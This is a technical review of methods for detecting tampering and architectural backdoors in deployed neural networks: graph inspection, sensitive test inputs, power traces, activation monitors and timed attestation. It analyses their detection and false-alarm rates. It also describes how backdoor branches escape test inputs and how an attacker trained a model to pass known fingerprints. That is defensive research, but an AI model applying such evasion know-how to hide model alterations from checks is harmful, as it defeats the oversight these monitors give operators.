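Hashes are of little use to the customer of a remote service. Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022) point out in *PublicCheck* that a dishonest provider can publish a fake hash. The provider might send the original file's hash while running a different file, and the customer can't see which file produced the answers.

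#### Inspecting the graph

If the defender has a trusted graph, a program can compare the suspect graph with it node by node, and nobody has to judge what looks malicious. Otherwise, a person or a scanner has to decide whether an unfamiliar structure is dangerous, and both make many mistakes.

The often-quoted finding that reviewers notice only 37% of inserted backdoors comes from a small study in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024). The 11 participants were five undergraduates, one graduate and five doctoral students recruited from a university computer science department, although Childress and colleagues describe them as professional reviewers. The participants had two minutes to look at each model's code and knew that it might contain a backdoor.

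The participants found the backdoor in 11 of 30 reviews of altered models. (The paper also gives the number as 10, but the results for the individual models add up to 11.) Eight of the 11 were on two of the six altered models. On the other four, participants found the backdoor in 3 of 19 reviews. In 25 reviews of clean models, they suspected a harmless part 10 times, or 40%. A reviewer's suspicion was therefore weak evidence that a model contained a backdoor.

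Participants most often wrongly suspected a standard piece of code that downloads trained weights from a web address, followed by code that rescales images with fixed numbers. Both could hide an attack in principle, so suspecting them wasn't foolish. Langford and colleagues call the results anecdotal because the sample was small. The numbers are from the 2024 preprint of their paper, which was published in 2025.

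Briglia and colleagues argue that such backdoors are even harder to find in models that process pictures and text together, because these models combine several modules.

Software tools can miss added logic too. Langford and colleagues warn that the visualization tool torchviz shows only components with learned weights, while most of their backdoors have none. They built their trigger detectors from ordinary operations such as addition and a function that returns a number's sign. They also found 1,067 exact ways to build the same basic logic gate with four operations, so a list of forbidden patterns wouldn't help much.

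They recommend checking the compiled graph after all optimization has finished, since this is closest to what the device runs. An attacker who doesn't know the weights can recognize a trigger only in data whose meaning is predictable, such as the raw input or the final output. So instead of searching the whole graph, a reviewer can follow these few paths and check that nothing unexpected reads from them. However, Langford and colleagues note that parts of the harmless object detector YOLOv5 look much like a backdoor.

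Automatic scanners have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Childress and colleagues cite a progress report on Protect AI's scanner, Guardian. It had examined 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and raised about 352,000 findings on 51,700 models. These findings include all kinds of unsafe or suspicious content, and it is unclear how many are suspected graph backdoors.

One of the flagged files is SoccerTwos.onnx, a popular public model that Guardian labels as containing an architectural backdoor. But according to Childress and colleagues, no public analysis has shown that the suspicious branches in such models can be triggered. The scanner's false-alarm rate is therefore unknown. Many flagged structures could have an innocent origin, such as the quantization operator that let one user's input influence another's output in 269 public models.

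#### Test inputs that react to changed weights

A defender who can't read the model can still send it inputs and compare its answers with those of the original. Ordinary pictures work poorly for this because an attacker tries to leave the answers to them unchanged. Several research groups have therefore designed inputs whose answers change easily when somebody alters the weights.

He, Zhang and Lee, in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, calculate which inputs react most strongly. If f(W, x) is the output for input x with weights W, a small change Δw in the weights changes the output by about

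(∂f/∂W) × Δw.

The larger the derivative, the more the output reacts to a given change. The method starts with an ordinary picture and adjusts its pixels step by step to increase the squared size of this derivative. It keeps the picture close to the original so that a dishonest provider does not recognize it as a test.

One picture isn't always enough, because a neuron that is inactive for that picture hides any change to the weights connected to it. He and colleagues therefore choose a set of pictures that together activate as many neurons as possible. The owner stores these pictures with the correct answers, later sends them to the deployed model, and treats even one different label as tampering.

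The tests covered four kinds of alteration: a backdoor in a face recognizer, two attacks on traffic-sign classifiers through poisoned training data, and compression of an image classifier. With one picture, the method missed between 2% and 49% of cases, depending on the alteration. With up to eight, it detected more than 99.95% of cases for each alteration. To miss the face-recognition backdoor at most once in 10,000 tests, the owner needed 3 of these pictures or 38 ordinary ones.

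These rates come from real detection tests, unlike most of the timing figures from attack papers. He and colleagues repeated each test 10,000 times with different selections of pictures, apparently on one altered model per attack. The repetitions show that the choice of pictures matters little, but they don't test the method on 10,000 different alterations.

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *TamperNN*, use a secret set of inputs called markers and need only the label that the model returns. If each marker changes its label with probability q after an alteration, and the markers react independently, then s markers detect the alteration with probability

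1 − (1 − q)ˢ.

The researchers compared several kinds of markers: random black-and-white images, test pictures whose label changed when they slightly disturbed all the weights, and pictures pushed just across the border between two classes. On a backdoored classifier for handwritten digits, 45.6% of the random images changed their label, compared with 5.2% of ordinary test pictures. By the formula, a detection rate of 99% would take 8 random images or 86 ordinary pictures. It would take more if the markers' labels tend to change together.

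The test did not detect very small alterations. When Le Merrer and Trédan set only the smallest weights to zero, accuracy fell by 0.02 percentage points and none of their 100 markers changed. A slightly milder alteration changed the weights but not the accuracy on 10,000 test images.

A newer method looks for inputs on which the model is undecided between many classes. Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, choose K classes and adjust a picture to maximize

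−Σ yᵢ log yᵢ,

where yᵢ is the predicted probability of class i and the sum covers the K classes. The maximum comes when all of them are equally likely, so a small change in the weights can push the answer in any of K directions.

Bai and colleagues tested six types of tampering on three image collections. For each type, they made ten altered models and tested each one 100 times. On CIFAR-10, tests with one picture detected 35.7% of the subtle "targeted" attacks when two classes were tied and 65.2% when all ten were tied. Tests with five pictures detected every case once enough classes were tied. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 detections without a miss would put the miss rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence, but if only the ten altered models count as independent cases, the limit is 26%.

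An attacker who knows the test pictures might alter a model without changing its answers to them. Bai and colleagues simulated this by generating another 1,000 pictures with the same method and training an altered model to keep its original answers to them. Those pictures became useless for detection, but the detection rate on the defender's own pictures fell by only about 10%. The defender therefore has to keep the pictures secret or use each one only once.

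#### Are false alarms impossible?

He and colleagues guarantee that their test produces no false alarms, and Le Merrer and Trédan say the same of theirs. Both claims rest on the argument that an intact model always gives the same answer to the same input, so a different answer must mean that the model has changed. Neither claim comes from counting errors in a large number of clean cases.

That is convincing if the model runs on the same hardware and software as before. But compilers and chips can round numbers slightly differently, and the test inputs are designed to be sensitive. A rounding difference might change the label of a picture on which ten classes are almost tied. Bai and colleagues' main results give detection rates but no false-alarm rate, so they don't show how often this happens.

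A developer can reduce false alarms by running the test pictures on every approved combination of chip, driver and compiler and discarding any picture whose label varies. The developer also needs new reference answers after each approved change to the model. Le Merrer and Trédan count quantization as an attack, and their test would report it even if the developer had ordered it.

Added branches are the more serious gap. The alterations in these studies all changed the weights, which tends to shift the answers to other inputs as well, whereas a well-made branch leaves those answers unchanged. Langford and colleagues built twelve kinds of graph backdoor that worked every time without reducing accuracy on clean images. When they trained models with and without the backdoor from the same random starting point, the weights were identical bit for bit. Without the trigger, such a model gives the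 same answers as the original, so test pictures will not reveal the backdoor unless one of them contains the trigger.

Timing has the opposite strengths, since a branch takes time to run even when it does not affect the answer. In the same experiments, eleven of the twelve kinds of backdoor slowed ResNet-18 by 3.5 to 8.0%, and the twelfth made it more than 100 times slower. Langford and colleagues measured these overheads but did not test whether a defender could detect them.

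### What a cost check adds for each defender

A developer who has the model file and a trusted copy should compare hashes on every device, not only on those with a timing alarm. The comparison takes seconds, detects changed weights as well as branches, and avoids the 1,000 false alarms. If a hash differs, the developer can compare the graphs and weights to find out why.

Timing is useful to the developer mainly when the file is intact but something else on the device, such as the compiler or runtime, may not be. An unexplained 5% slowdown would then be a good reason to recompile the model with trusted tools and audit the runtime. Timing might also help a reviewer who has no trusted graph decide which of many downloaded models to examine first. A fairly high false-alarm rate is acceptable there because each false alarm only wastes a review.

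The owner of a locked camera would benefit from combining timing with test inputs, because timing can detect added branches and test inputs can detect changed weights. Most of the specially designed inputs require the original weights, which only the maker has. Random images require only the input format, so the owner could show them to the suspect camera and a trusted one and compare the answers. The lens and lighting would alter the images a little, so some differences would be harmless. The owner should first test how often two trusted cameras disagree.

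The owner can't confirm a timing alarm without help, but reinstalling the maker's signed software is a reasonable next step. If the camera returns to its old speed, the installation may have removed an alteration or reset a setting that made the camera slow. If it stays slow, the chip or an official update is a more likely cause. To find out what happened, the owner needs the maker to read the file from the camera before the reinstallation overwrites it.

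Timing is of little use to the customer of a remote service, because changes in load and hardware would cause too many false alarms. Test inputs work better here. In *PublicCheck*, an independent server that both sides trust supplies ordinary-looking pictures with the correct answers, and the customer sends the pictures to the service as ordinary queries. The tests detected all the alterations with fewer than ten queries. They covered altered and compressed models, though, so a provider who adds a branch that never changes an ordinary answer could probably still pass.

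## Do layer timings, hardware counters and power traces reveal more?

Finer measurements can reveal alterations that total running time doesn't show, but the evidence comes from a few small experiments. On one microcontroller, power traces revealed changed weights, which a timing test can't normally detect. In one study, statistics from each layer revealed most flipped weight bits, but in another they did no better than guessing.

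### What a total running time hides

The total running time includes noise from every layer, but an alteration may add time in only one place. Meta's FBDetect avoids this problem by measuring individual functions, and the same approach works for layers. If L layers have independent running times with equal variance, a test on the total needs L times as many runs as a test on the affected layer alone.

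For example, suppose ResNet50's total time varies by 2 milliseconds and its 50 layers contribute equally to this noise, so that each layer varies by 0.28 milliseconds. A defender could then detect an extra 0.2 milliseconds in a known layer with 35 runs of each model, instead of the 1,713 needed when timing the total. Usually the defender doesn't know which layer to test and has to check all 50. Dividing a 5% false-alarm rate among them leaves 0.1% per layer, which raises the number to 77 runs, still 22 times fewer than for the total.

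Real layers share much of their noise, because a drop in clock speed slows all of them. They can therefore serve as references for one another, the way a second, trusted network can for the whole model. In ResNet50, an extra 0.2 milliseconds is 0.2% of the total running time but 11% of an average layer's 1.8 milliseconds. If one layer takes 11% longer and the rest are unchanged, the defender should look at that layer.

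A trace can also show changes that cancel out in the total running time. An attacker could replace one layer with a faster version and add a branch that takes up the time saved. The total would stay the same, but the two altered parts of the trace would no longer match the baseline.

Such a trace can be hard to get. A profiler can record each layer's time, but it needs access to the runtime, and a defender with that access can often read the graph too. If the attacker has compromised the runtime, its timings may be false. The owner of a locked device has to record the trace from outside, for example by measuring the device's power use.

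### Designs that attackers can infer from timing

*Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels* (Duddu, Samanta and colleagues, 2018) shows that an attacker can estimate a neural network's depth using only its total running time. For image classifiers on ordinary processors, the time rose linearly with the number of layers, including in networks with connections that skip layers. The attacker times many networks of known depth on the same type of processor, fits a curve, and uses it to estimate the depth of an unknown network. An automatic search then looks for a network of that depth that gives similar answers. Duddu and colleagues report that the copy's accuracy came within 5% of the original's.

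A trace of single instructions contains much more information. In *DNN Latency Sequencing*, a 2026 conference paper, Park, Kong and colleagues attacked models inside Intel SGX, a processor feature that keeps a program's memory secret even from the operating system. The attacker controls the operating system, sets a timer that interrupts the model after nearly every instruction, and records how long each step takes. A single duration reveals little because most instructions take only a few processor cycles, but a sequence of durations can identify the function that is running, and the order of the functions reveals the layers.

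The interruptions aren't perfectly regular. Sometimes two instructions run between them and sometimes none, so Park and colleagues average several traces. They recovered the designs of randomly generated models with 97.3% accuracy for the software library Darknet, 96.4% for TensorFlow Lite and 93.6% for ONNX Runtime.

These results show that a network's structure has measurable effects, but recognizing a design is easier than noticing a small addition to it. The designs an attacker has to tell apart differ in many places. For example, the VGG family of classifiers has versions with 11 to 19 layers, and every extra layer makes them easier to distinguish. An altered model may differ from the original by a fraction of a millisecond in one place.

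Errors also harm the attacker less than the defender. A copied model with one wrong filter size may still work well, but a defender who misjudged 2.7% of clean models would raise 270 false alarms a day in a fleet of 10,000 cameras checked once a day.

The defender has one advantage over an attacker, because a defender with a baseline only has to compare two traces of what should be the same model, while an attacker has to work out an unknown design. In principle, someone who controls a computer but can't open its encrypted model could use the single-stepping method to make this comparison.

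### Power traces

Chip testers have used power measurements to look for malicious circuits. Such a circuit draws a little power even before it is triggered, and its connections can slow the signals on nearby wires. Testers can therefore compare the power use or signal delays of a suspect chip with those of a trusted one. Small manufacturing differences between the two chips can hide the effects of a small circuit.

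*Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) applies power measurements to neural networks and cites two studies, from 2011 and 2016, that used such measurements to study malicious circuits. Paul and Zuzak record the baseline on the same device they later check, which avoids differences between chips.

Power can reveal changes that latency can't. A processor uses energy when bits inside it switch between 0 and 1, so its power use depends on the numbers it handles as well as the operations it performs. Two models that differ only in their weights therefore produce slightly different power traces.

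Paul and Zuzak tested this on an STM32F303RC, a small microcontroller of the kind found in sensors and wearable devices. They placed a 10-ohm resistor in its power supply and measured the voltage across it 96 million times per second.

Before deployment, the defender runs the clean model 500 times on the same test input and records the power each time. Single traces are so noisy that clean and altered models look alike. The device's frequency spectrum had a clear peak at 225 kHz, which the researchers attributed to the model's computations, so they filtered out everything more than 1% above or below it. They picked one filtered trace at random as the template and calculated its correlation with each of the other 499. The correlation is 1 for traces with exactly the same shape and near 0 for unrelated ones.

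Later, the defender runs the deployed model five times on the same input, filters the traces and correlates each one with the template. A Mann–Whitney rank test then compares the five new similarity scores with the 499 old ones. If the two sets differ too much, the defender raises an alarm.

The size of the baseline limits how small the probability can be. Five scores can be placed in a ranking of 504 in about 266 billion ways. If all five are the lowest, the exact two-sided probability is 2 divided by that number, or about 8 × 10⁻¹². A test of five traces against five has only 252 possible arrangements, so its probability can never be below 2/252, or 0.8%.

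The alarm threshold was a probability of 10⁻⁵, although the paper gives it as 10⁻⁵ percent in some places. With 499 baseline scores, the test can reach either value. But anyone repeating it has to calculate the probability exactly, because the usual normal approximation can't go below about 1 in 8,500 for five scores.

The experiments used four models: a keyword recognizer, a detector for people in pictures, and two small image classifiers. Paul and Zuzak altered each of them in three ways, with 100 versions of each:

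- They retrained the whole model with a trigger in 20% of one class's training examples.
- They froze all layers except the last and fine-tuned that one on randomly labeled data.
- They changed four weights in the last layer.

Adding 100 checks of each unmodified model brings the total to 1,600 test cases, of which 400 were clean. With five inferences per check and power data from the last layer only, the method detected all 1,200 altered models and raised no false alarms. The paper also mentions 800 clean and 2,400 altered cases because it counts the checks with five and ten inferences separately.

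By the 3/n rule, 400 clean checks without an alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 0.75%. In a fleet of 10,000 devices checked once a day, that would be 75 false alarms daily. The true rate may be far lower, but 400 checks are too few to show it. They also covered only four models, with 100 checks each, all apparently on one microcontroller. If false alarms depend mostly on the model or the conditions during a session, there were only about four independent cases, and the upper limit is 53%.

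The threshold of 10⁻⁵ doesn't guarantee a lower rate either, because all five traces might shift together on a warmer day. Paul and Zuzak acknowledge that a failing component or a change in the environment can also cause an alarm, and that the method can't identify the cause.

The results with three inferences are hard to explain. The method raised false alarms in 205 of 400 checks on clean models (51%). It detected 71% of the fully retrained models, 55% of the fine-tuned ones and 17% of those with four changed weights, so it flagged clean models more often than models with four changed weights. The paper attributes this to the small sample, since the rank test's recommended minimum is five. But a small sample should mainly cause missed detections. An exact rank test with a threshold of 10⁻⁵ should almost never raise a false alarm, even with three traces, if the conditions are the same. Somebody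 should repeat the experiment before relying on the perfect score with five inferences.

In another test, the researchers changed either the whole second layer of the smallest model, one weight in it or a single bit, making each kind of change 100 times. They detected all 300 changes at that layer and at every later one. The evidence grew stronger in later layers because each layer passes its changed results to the next. This is a reason to monitor the last layer, where any change that affects the answer must appear.

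Michscan needs no information about the model's weights, but it needs good access to the device. The owner has to open the case, insert a resistor and record the baseline while the model is still clean. The test program also sent a signal before and after each layer so the researchers could line up the traces. The owner of a locked device can't add such signals and would have to find the layers from patterns in the power use. Paul and Zuzak suggest this approach but didn't test it.

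They also assume that no other program runs on the device, which is realistic for a simple sensor but not for a phone or for a camera that compresses video while its model runs. Each device needs its own baseline, which the owner has to renew after every approved change to the model.

### Hardware counters

Most processors contain hardware counters, registers that count events such as instructions executed or memory accesses. They could help check models because the number of instructions should depend much less on temperature and clock speed than the running time does. A count across all cores would also include the instructions of an added branch that runs on an otherwise idle core, even if the latency stayed the same. The count still varies somewhat with the input and with other programs, so the defender needs the same precautions as in a timing test.

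Security researchers have long used hardware counters to look for malware, with disputed success. *Silent Blindness* (Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues, 2026) traces this history from Demme and colleagues, who showed that malware detection from these counters was feasible. Zhou and colleagues and Kazdagli and colleagues later questioned how much of the reported accuracy would hold in a realistic evaluation. Basu and colleagues calculated limits on what a detector can find if it reads the counters only at intervals. Islam and colleagues reconstructed how a detector worked and evaded it with little effort.

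A processor can record only a few kinds of events at once. According to Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues, practical detectors are limited to two to four counters.

Checking a neural network should be easier than detecting malware in one respect. A malware detector has to recognize harmful behavior among thousands of different programs, while a defender with a clean model can compare the suspect model with it on the same input. But the dispute is a reason not to judge a detector by its accuracy in the laboratory. A detector may learn to recognize the particular programs or recording sessions in its training data and then fail on new ones. The defender should therefore test it on devices, software versions and alterations that were not in that data.

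### Statistics from each layer

Some researchers propose counters designed for neural networks. These counters record statistics of the activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. The statistics measure what the model computes rather than the resources it uses, so they can change even if the operations and their timing stay the same.

Rahaman and colleagues tried this approach in an appendix to *(A)iSpy*. For every layer, they recorded the running time, sparsity (the share of activations that are zero), entropy (how evenly the values are spread), mean and standard deviation. They collected 150 executions with an active attack and 150 normal ones. To tell them apart, they used a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. In each of ten rounds, they trained it on 270 executions and tested it on the remaining 30.

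The classifier was right 48% of the time, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer. Its ROC-AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen altered execution as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, was 0.492, and guessing gives 0.5. The area under its precision-recall curve was 0.536, and guessing gives about 0.5 here. When the classifier also had to name the type of attack, its accuracy was 49.66%, no better than always answering "normal".

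With 300 executions, chance alone can move the accuracy by almost 6 percentage points in either direction. The experiment therefore shows that this classifier is very unlikely to be a useful detector with these features, but it doesn't prove that the layers contain no trace of the attack. Differences between input pictures may have hidden small effects. A test that runs one fixed input many times and compares the results with a baseline, as Michscan does, might be more sensitive. Rahaman and colleagues suggest finer measurements or longer sequences as the next step.

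Similar statistics worked much better in *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026), whose first author also led the (A)iSpy study. BARE-AI is a proposed addition to AI chips that looks for flipped bits in a model's weights. An attacker can flip bits without access to the model file, for example by repeatedly accessing neighboring memory cells until the stored data changes.

BARE-AI's counters record the sparsity, entropy, mean, spread and distribution shape of each layer's activations, and how far the activations have moved from a stored clean profile. A detector trained on clean and attacked models evaluates these numbers. In tests with ResNet-18 and ViT-B, another image classifier, the detector's accuracy was 91.3% after one random flip, with a false-alarm rate of 4.2%, and 97.4% after eight, with a false-alarm rate of 2.9%.

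Accuracy counts both the tampered models that the detector catches and the clean models that it judges correctly, so it can differ from the detection rate. If half the tests used clean models, an accuracy of 91.3% with 4.2% false alarms would mean a detection rate of about 87%.

The results depended strongly on which bits flipped. A computer stores a weight such as −0.037 as a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a mantissa that holds its digits:

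| Flipped bits | Detection accuracy | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 95–98% | 2–3% |
| Sign | 90–93% | 5% |
| Mantissa | 70–75% | 10–15% |

Flipping an exponent bit can make a small weight enormous, which disturbs every later layer. Most flips in the mantissa change the weight only slightly, so they usually do less damage and leave less to detect.

The detector seems to generalize to other kinds of bit flips. When Rahaman and colleagues trained it on one attack and tested it on another, its accuracy fell only from 95.5% to 93.8%. It was less reliable on some language models. For BERT-Large, detection accuracy was only 74% with 200 flips, but those flips cut the model's own accuracy from 91% to 1.25%, so a user would probably notice the useless answers first.

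BARE-AI does not yet exist as a chip. Rahaman and colleagues imitated the counters in software on a GPU and combined three large classifiers into a detector. To estimate the hardware overhead, they used design software to lay out a much smaller detector, with layers of 16, 8 and 4 artificial neurons, and compared it with scaled measurements of an older AI chip. The detection rates and the overhead therefore come from different detectors. The most informative measurements included the loss, which compares the model's answer with the correct one, and the correct answer is normally unavailable on a deployed device.

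The monitor's estimated overhead is about 2.5% in energy, less than 4% in chip area and 9 to 12% in running time. With only 20 counters, the extra time drops to 6.3% and the detection accuracy is 93.6%. Even then, the monitor would slow a model more than most added branches do. Anyone who also uses timing tests would have to record the baseline with the monitor switched on.

### Checking each answer against normal ranges

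*TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) uses a simpler monitor that needs no examples of attacks. It records eight numbers for each input: the mean and spread of the input, the mean and sparsity of the activations after the first layer, the largest activation in a later layer, and three measures of confidence in the answer.

During preparation, the defender runs the clean model on many ordinary pictures. For each possible answer, TERMon learns a normal range for each of the eight numbers. It divides the allowed false-alarm rate of 1% equally among the eight ranges, so each range leaves out 0.125% of the clean values, half at each end. Later, TERMon flags an inference if any number falls outside its range for the answer the model gave.

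Sateesan and Dushku chose separate ranges because an alteration may affect only one number. A combined score would mix that very unusual value with seven normal ones. Among pictures with greatly changed contrast, a limit on the spread of the input alone flagged 82.4%, while a combined distance over all eight numbers flagged 27.6%.

The tests used a small image classifier with about 600,000 weights. On 8,000 new pictures, TERMon flagged 1.03% of the clean model's inferences. The researchers then created and tested 18 altered models by flipping between 1 and 500 random bits in the weights, adding flips in three separate series. Eight were as accurate as before, and TERMon flagged 1.0 to 1.1% of their inferences, about the same as for the clean model. The other ten lost 49.6 to 73.7 percentage points of accuracy, and TERMon flagged 66.5 to 100% of their inferences.

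The number of flips hardly predicted the damage. In one series, 10 flips made the model useless, while in another, 200 had no measurable effect. The 18 models aren't independent, since each contains all the earlier flips in its series.

A flag rate of about 1% on clean inferences is too high for an alarm after every flag. A camera that processes ten pictures per second would produce almost 9,000 flags a day. TERMon therefore raises an alarm only if at least two of the last three inferences have flags. If each inference has a flag with probability p, independently of the others, the probability for one group of three is

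3p²(1 − p) + p³.

For the clean model this is 0.032%, which is still about 270 groups a day at ten pictures per second. A stricter rule, requiring four flags in six inferences, would give one false alarm per 9.2 million clean inferences, or one every 11 days for this camera. By the same calculation, it would detect the least conspicuous harmful alteration within twelve inferences 93.6% of the time.

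These calculations probably underestimate how many false alarms would occur with a real camera. Successive video frames look alike, so one unusual scene can cause many flags in a row. TERMon also flagged 76.2% of pictures with strongly changed contrast and 15.3% of those with heavy artificial fog, although the model was intact. A dirty lens or fog could therefore cause a false alarm.

Sateesan and Dushku built the part that makes the decision on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a developer can configure. It uses about 7% of the logic on a small board and decides within two clock cycles, or about 15 nanoseconds. That doesn't include the time to calculate the eight numbers, which the board's ordinary processor does in this prototype. The estimated power use is 151 milliwatts.

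The table lists the four methods together. The entries for BARE-AI refer to small numbers of random flips.

| Method | What it records | Tampering in the tests | Detection | False alarms | Hardware in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michscan | Power use during one layer | Changed weights | 1,200 of 1,200 models | 0 of 400 checks | Real microcontroller |
| (A)iSpy experiment | Time and activation statistics of each layer | Attacks that act while the model runs | 48% accuracy (guessing: 50%) | Not given separately | Counters added to a running model |
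| BARE-AI | Activation statistics of each layer | Flipped weight bits | 91–97% accuracy | 2.9–4.2% | Counters imitated on a GPU |
| TERMon | Eight numbers per inference | Flipped weight bits | 66.5–100% of inferences if harmful, about 1% if harmless | 1.03% of inferences | Decision circuit on an FPGA |

The tests of Michscan, BARE-AI and TERMon did not include an added branch. TERMon would probably miss a branch that leaves ordinary answers unchanged, because none of its eight numbers would change until the trigger appeared. BARE-AI might miss it too if its counters covered only the original layers. A power trace is more promising, since the device has to compute the branch for every input. On a microcontroller that does one thing at a time, the branch would also shift the rest of the trace, so the trace should no longer match the template.

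## Can a time limit prove that a model is unmodified?

Under strict conditions, a time limit can give strong evidence about a device, but this evidence extends to a model only if the checked code itself loads and runs it. In timed attestation, the defender times a special task rather than the model's ordinary work. The device can finish this task by the deadline only if its checking code is unaltered. Tests on a PC and a GPU detected very small changes to that code, but none of the tests involved an altered neural network.

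In attestation, a device gives a remote party, the verifier, evidence of what it is running. Ordinary latency tests are passive, meaning that the defender measures a model doing its usual job and hopes that tampering makes it slower. An adversary who knows about a passive test can choose changes that add little or no running time.

*Gray-Box Software Integrity Checking via Side-Channels* (Liu and Vasserman, 2018) points out that many methods based on power measurements assume that malicious code is fairly long and that its author has not tried to hide its effect. Timed attestation can detect a change to a single instruction, but it interrupts the device's normal work. The device also has to support it, so the owner of a locked camera can't add it later.

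Liu and Vasserman looked for a passive method that is just as sensitive. They held a probe near a chip, recorded its electromagnetic signals and compared them with predictions for every clock cycle. The equipment cost less than $2,100, and they took the baseline from a second board of the same model. But they ran the processors at only 1 MHz, thousands of times slower than a modern phone's processor, so that an inexpensive oscilloscope could keep up.

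### How a timed challenge works

A timed challenge has four steps:

1. The verifier sends the device a random number, the challenge, and starts a clock.
2. Code on the device reads through memory in an order that depends on the challenge and combines what it reads into one number, the checksum.
3. The device sends back the checksum.
4. The verifier checks that the answer arrived before the deadline and that it matches the correct one, which the verifier computes from its own copy of the memory contents.

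The challenge has to be unpredictable, or a device could store the right answer in advance. Each step of the checksum depends on the result of the previous one, so the device can't skip or reorder steps. Altered code has to do extra work to produce the right answer, which is supposed to make it miss the deadline. This only works if the original code is already as fast as possible. Otherwise an attacker could speed it up and use the time saved for the extra work.

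SWATT, an early system for small devices, applies this procedure to the device's entire memory. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, note that this takes too long on systems with large memories. Part of the reason is that random reading is inefficient. Reading each of M memory locations at least once takes an average of about

M × (ln M + 0.58)

random reads. A device with 16,384 locations needs about 168,000 reads, or 10 per location. For the 25.6 million weights of ResNet50, the number is about 450 million, or 18 per weight. An ordinary hash reads each weight only once.

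### Pioneer

*Pioneer* (Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, 2005) avoided this problem by timing only a small piece of code. Its checksum covers a "verification function", which contains the checksum code itself, a hash function and code for sending the results. If the correct checksum arrives in time, the verifier can trust the hash function. The hash function then hashes a larger program and starts it, a step that needs no deadline.

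Seshadri and colleagues had to choose a task long enough for tampering to show up despite network delay. Let c be the processor's clock speed, a the most time an attacker could gain from a faster network and faster memory access, and o the number of extra clock cycles that tampering costs in each round of the checksum. The number of rounds, n, must then satisfy

n > c × a / o.

The processor ran at 2.8 GHz. Round trips on the local network took less than 0.25 milliseconds, and preparing the memory in advance could save another 0.0016 milliseconds. The fastest tampering method the researchers knew of added 0.6 cycles per round. With these values, the formula gives about 1.17 million rounds. The researchers rounded this up to 1.25 million and doubled it to reduce false alarms.

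With 2.5 million rounds, the clean code took around 49 milliseconds. Tampering added about 0.54 milliseconds, or 1.1%. The deadline was 0.25 milliseconds after the expected running time, so even an attacker with no network delay would have missed it.

The researchers tested Pioneer for two hours at each of two locations on their network, sending one challenge to the clean code and another to the altered code every two minutes. They detected the altered code every time, but at one location 5 of 60 replies from the clean code (8%) were late because the estimate of the network delay was too low. They suggest measuring the delay just before each challenge. The altered code was the version they expected to be hardest to detect, so Pioneer might still miss a faster version that they had not thought of.

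Pioneer can check more than the program it starts. Seshadri and colleagues used it to start a monitor that repeatedly hashed the core of Linux. Rootkits are programs that hide an intruder inside the operating system, and the monitor detected all publicly known rootkits for that series of Linux. A similar monitor could hash a model's weights.

### SAGE

SAGE applies the same idea to Nvidia's A100, a GPU for data centers. The verifier runs on the same machine's main processor, where Intel SGX protects it. The checksum code is designed to use the whole GPU at once, including every processing unit and every register (a small store for numbers in current use). Any additional program would then have to take resources from the checksum and delay it.

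Ivanov and colleagues timed four versions. The last column gives the time the main processor needed to compute the correct answer on an AMD machine and an Intel machine.

| Version | Average time on the GPU (s) | Share of the GPU's peak speed | Time to compute the correct answer (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.4941 | 99% | 21.6 or 102 |
| Basic, with one extra instruction | 0.4977 | 98% | 21.6 or 102 |
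| Self-modifying | 0.1309 | 75% | 10 or 47 |
| Self-modifying, with an added inner loop | 12.40 | 100% | 497 or 2,337 |

The extra instruction did nothing, but it ran in each of 100,000 rounds and added 3.6 milliseconds, or 0.7%, to the running time. The basic version's running time had a standard deviation of 0.9 milliseconds over 100 runs. Ivanov and colleagues set the deadline 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds. The fastest run with the extra instruction took 0.4966 seconds, missing the deadline by only 0.2 milliseconds.

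Ivanov and colleagues conclude that nobody can insert an instruction without a detectable delay. The data don't establish this, because the test could miss up to 3% of altered runs and still catch all 100 that were tried. The expected false-alarm rate is about 0.5%, and the verifier repeats the test after a late reply. Each repeat also gives an altered device another chance to pass, so the verifier should limit the number of attempts.

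The result also applies only to the basic version. The complete design contains self-modifying code, which rewrites one of its own instructions in every round. This ties the answer more closely to the code that is running. But the GPU couldn't reload the changed instructions fast enough and reached only 75% of its peak speed. Because a quarter of the GPU's speed was unused, extra work is less certain to cause a delay. Ivanov and colleagues did not repeat the one-instruction test on this version.

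An inner loop brings the speed back to 100%, but then the verifier needs 8 to 39 minutes to compute the answer, which the researchers consider impractical. They think that GPU makers, who know the hardware in detail, could solve the problem.

Once the GPU has passed the check, the verification function computes a hash of the user's program and starts it. The program then runs at its normal speed. Multiplying two large matrices took 215 million clock cycles with or without SAGE. The check beforehand took about 757 million cycles, but this overhead would be negligible for a model that runs for hours after one check.

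### Conditions for a guarantee

A correct answer before the deadline rules out tampering only if several conditions hold:

| Condition | Pioneer | SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Known hardware | Processor model, clock speed and memory delay | GPU model, number of cores, memory design and clock speed |
| No faster code | Simple instructions in a fixed order; no proof | Code at 99% of peak speed in the basic version; no proof |
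| No outside help | The device can contact only the verifier | Deadline too short to use a remote GPU; fastest local GPU checked first |
| Bounded delay | 0.25 ms on a local network | About 0.0005 ms on the connection inside the machine |
| Link to the program that runs | Hash, then immediate start | Hash, then immediate start |

The verifier needs the expected running time for the particular GPU, measured when its software was known to be clean. A figure for the GPU model is not precise enough, because Sinha and colleagues found that running time varied by 7 to 9% among GPUs of the same type, over ten times the delay from SAGE's extra instruction. An attacker must also be unable to swap the chip for a faster one or raise its clock speed.

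Nobody has shown that the checksum code in either system is the fastest possible. Seshadri and colleagues call such a proof an open problem. They arranged Pioneer's instructions partly by trial and error, because details of how the processor handled them were not public. Ivanov and colleagues had to work out the format of Nvidia's instructions. Their hand-optimized code was about 230% faster than the version Nvidia's tools produced, so an attacker could have sped up that version considerably.

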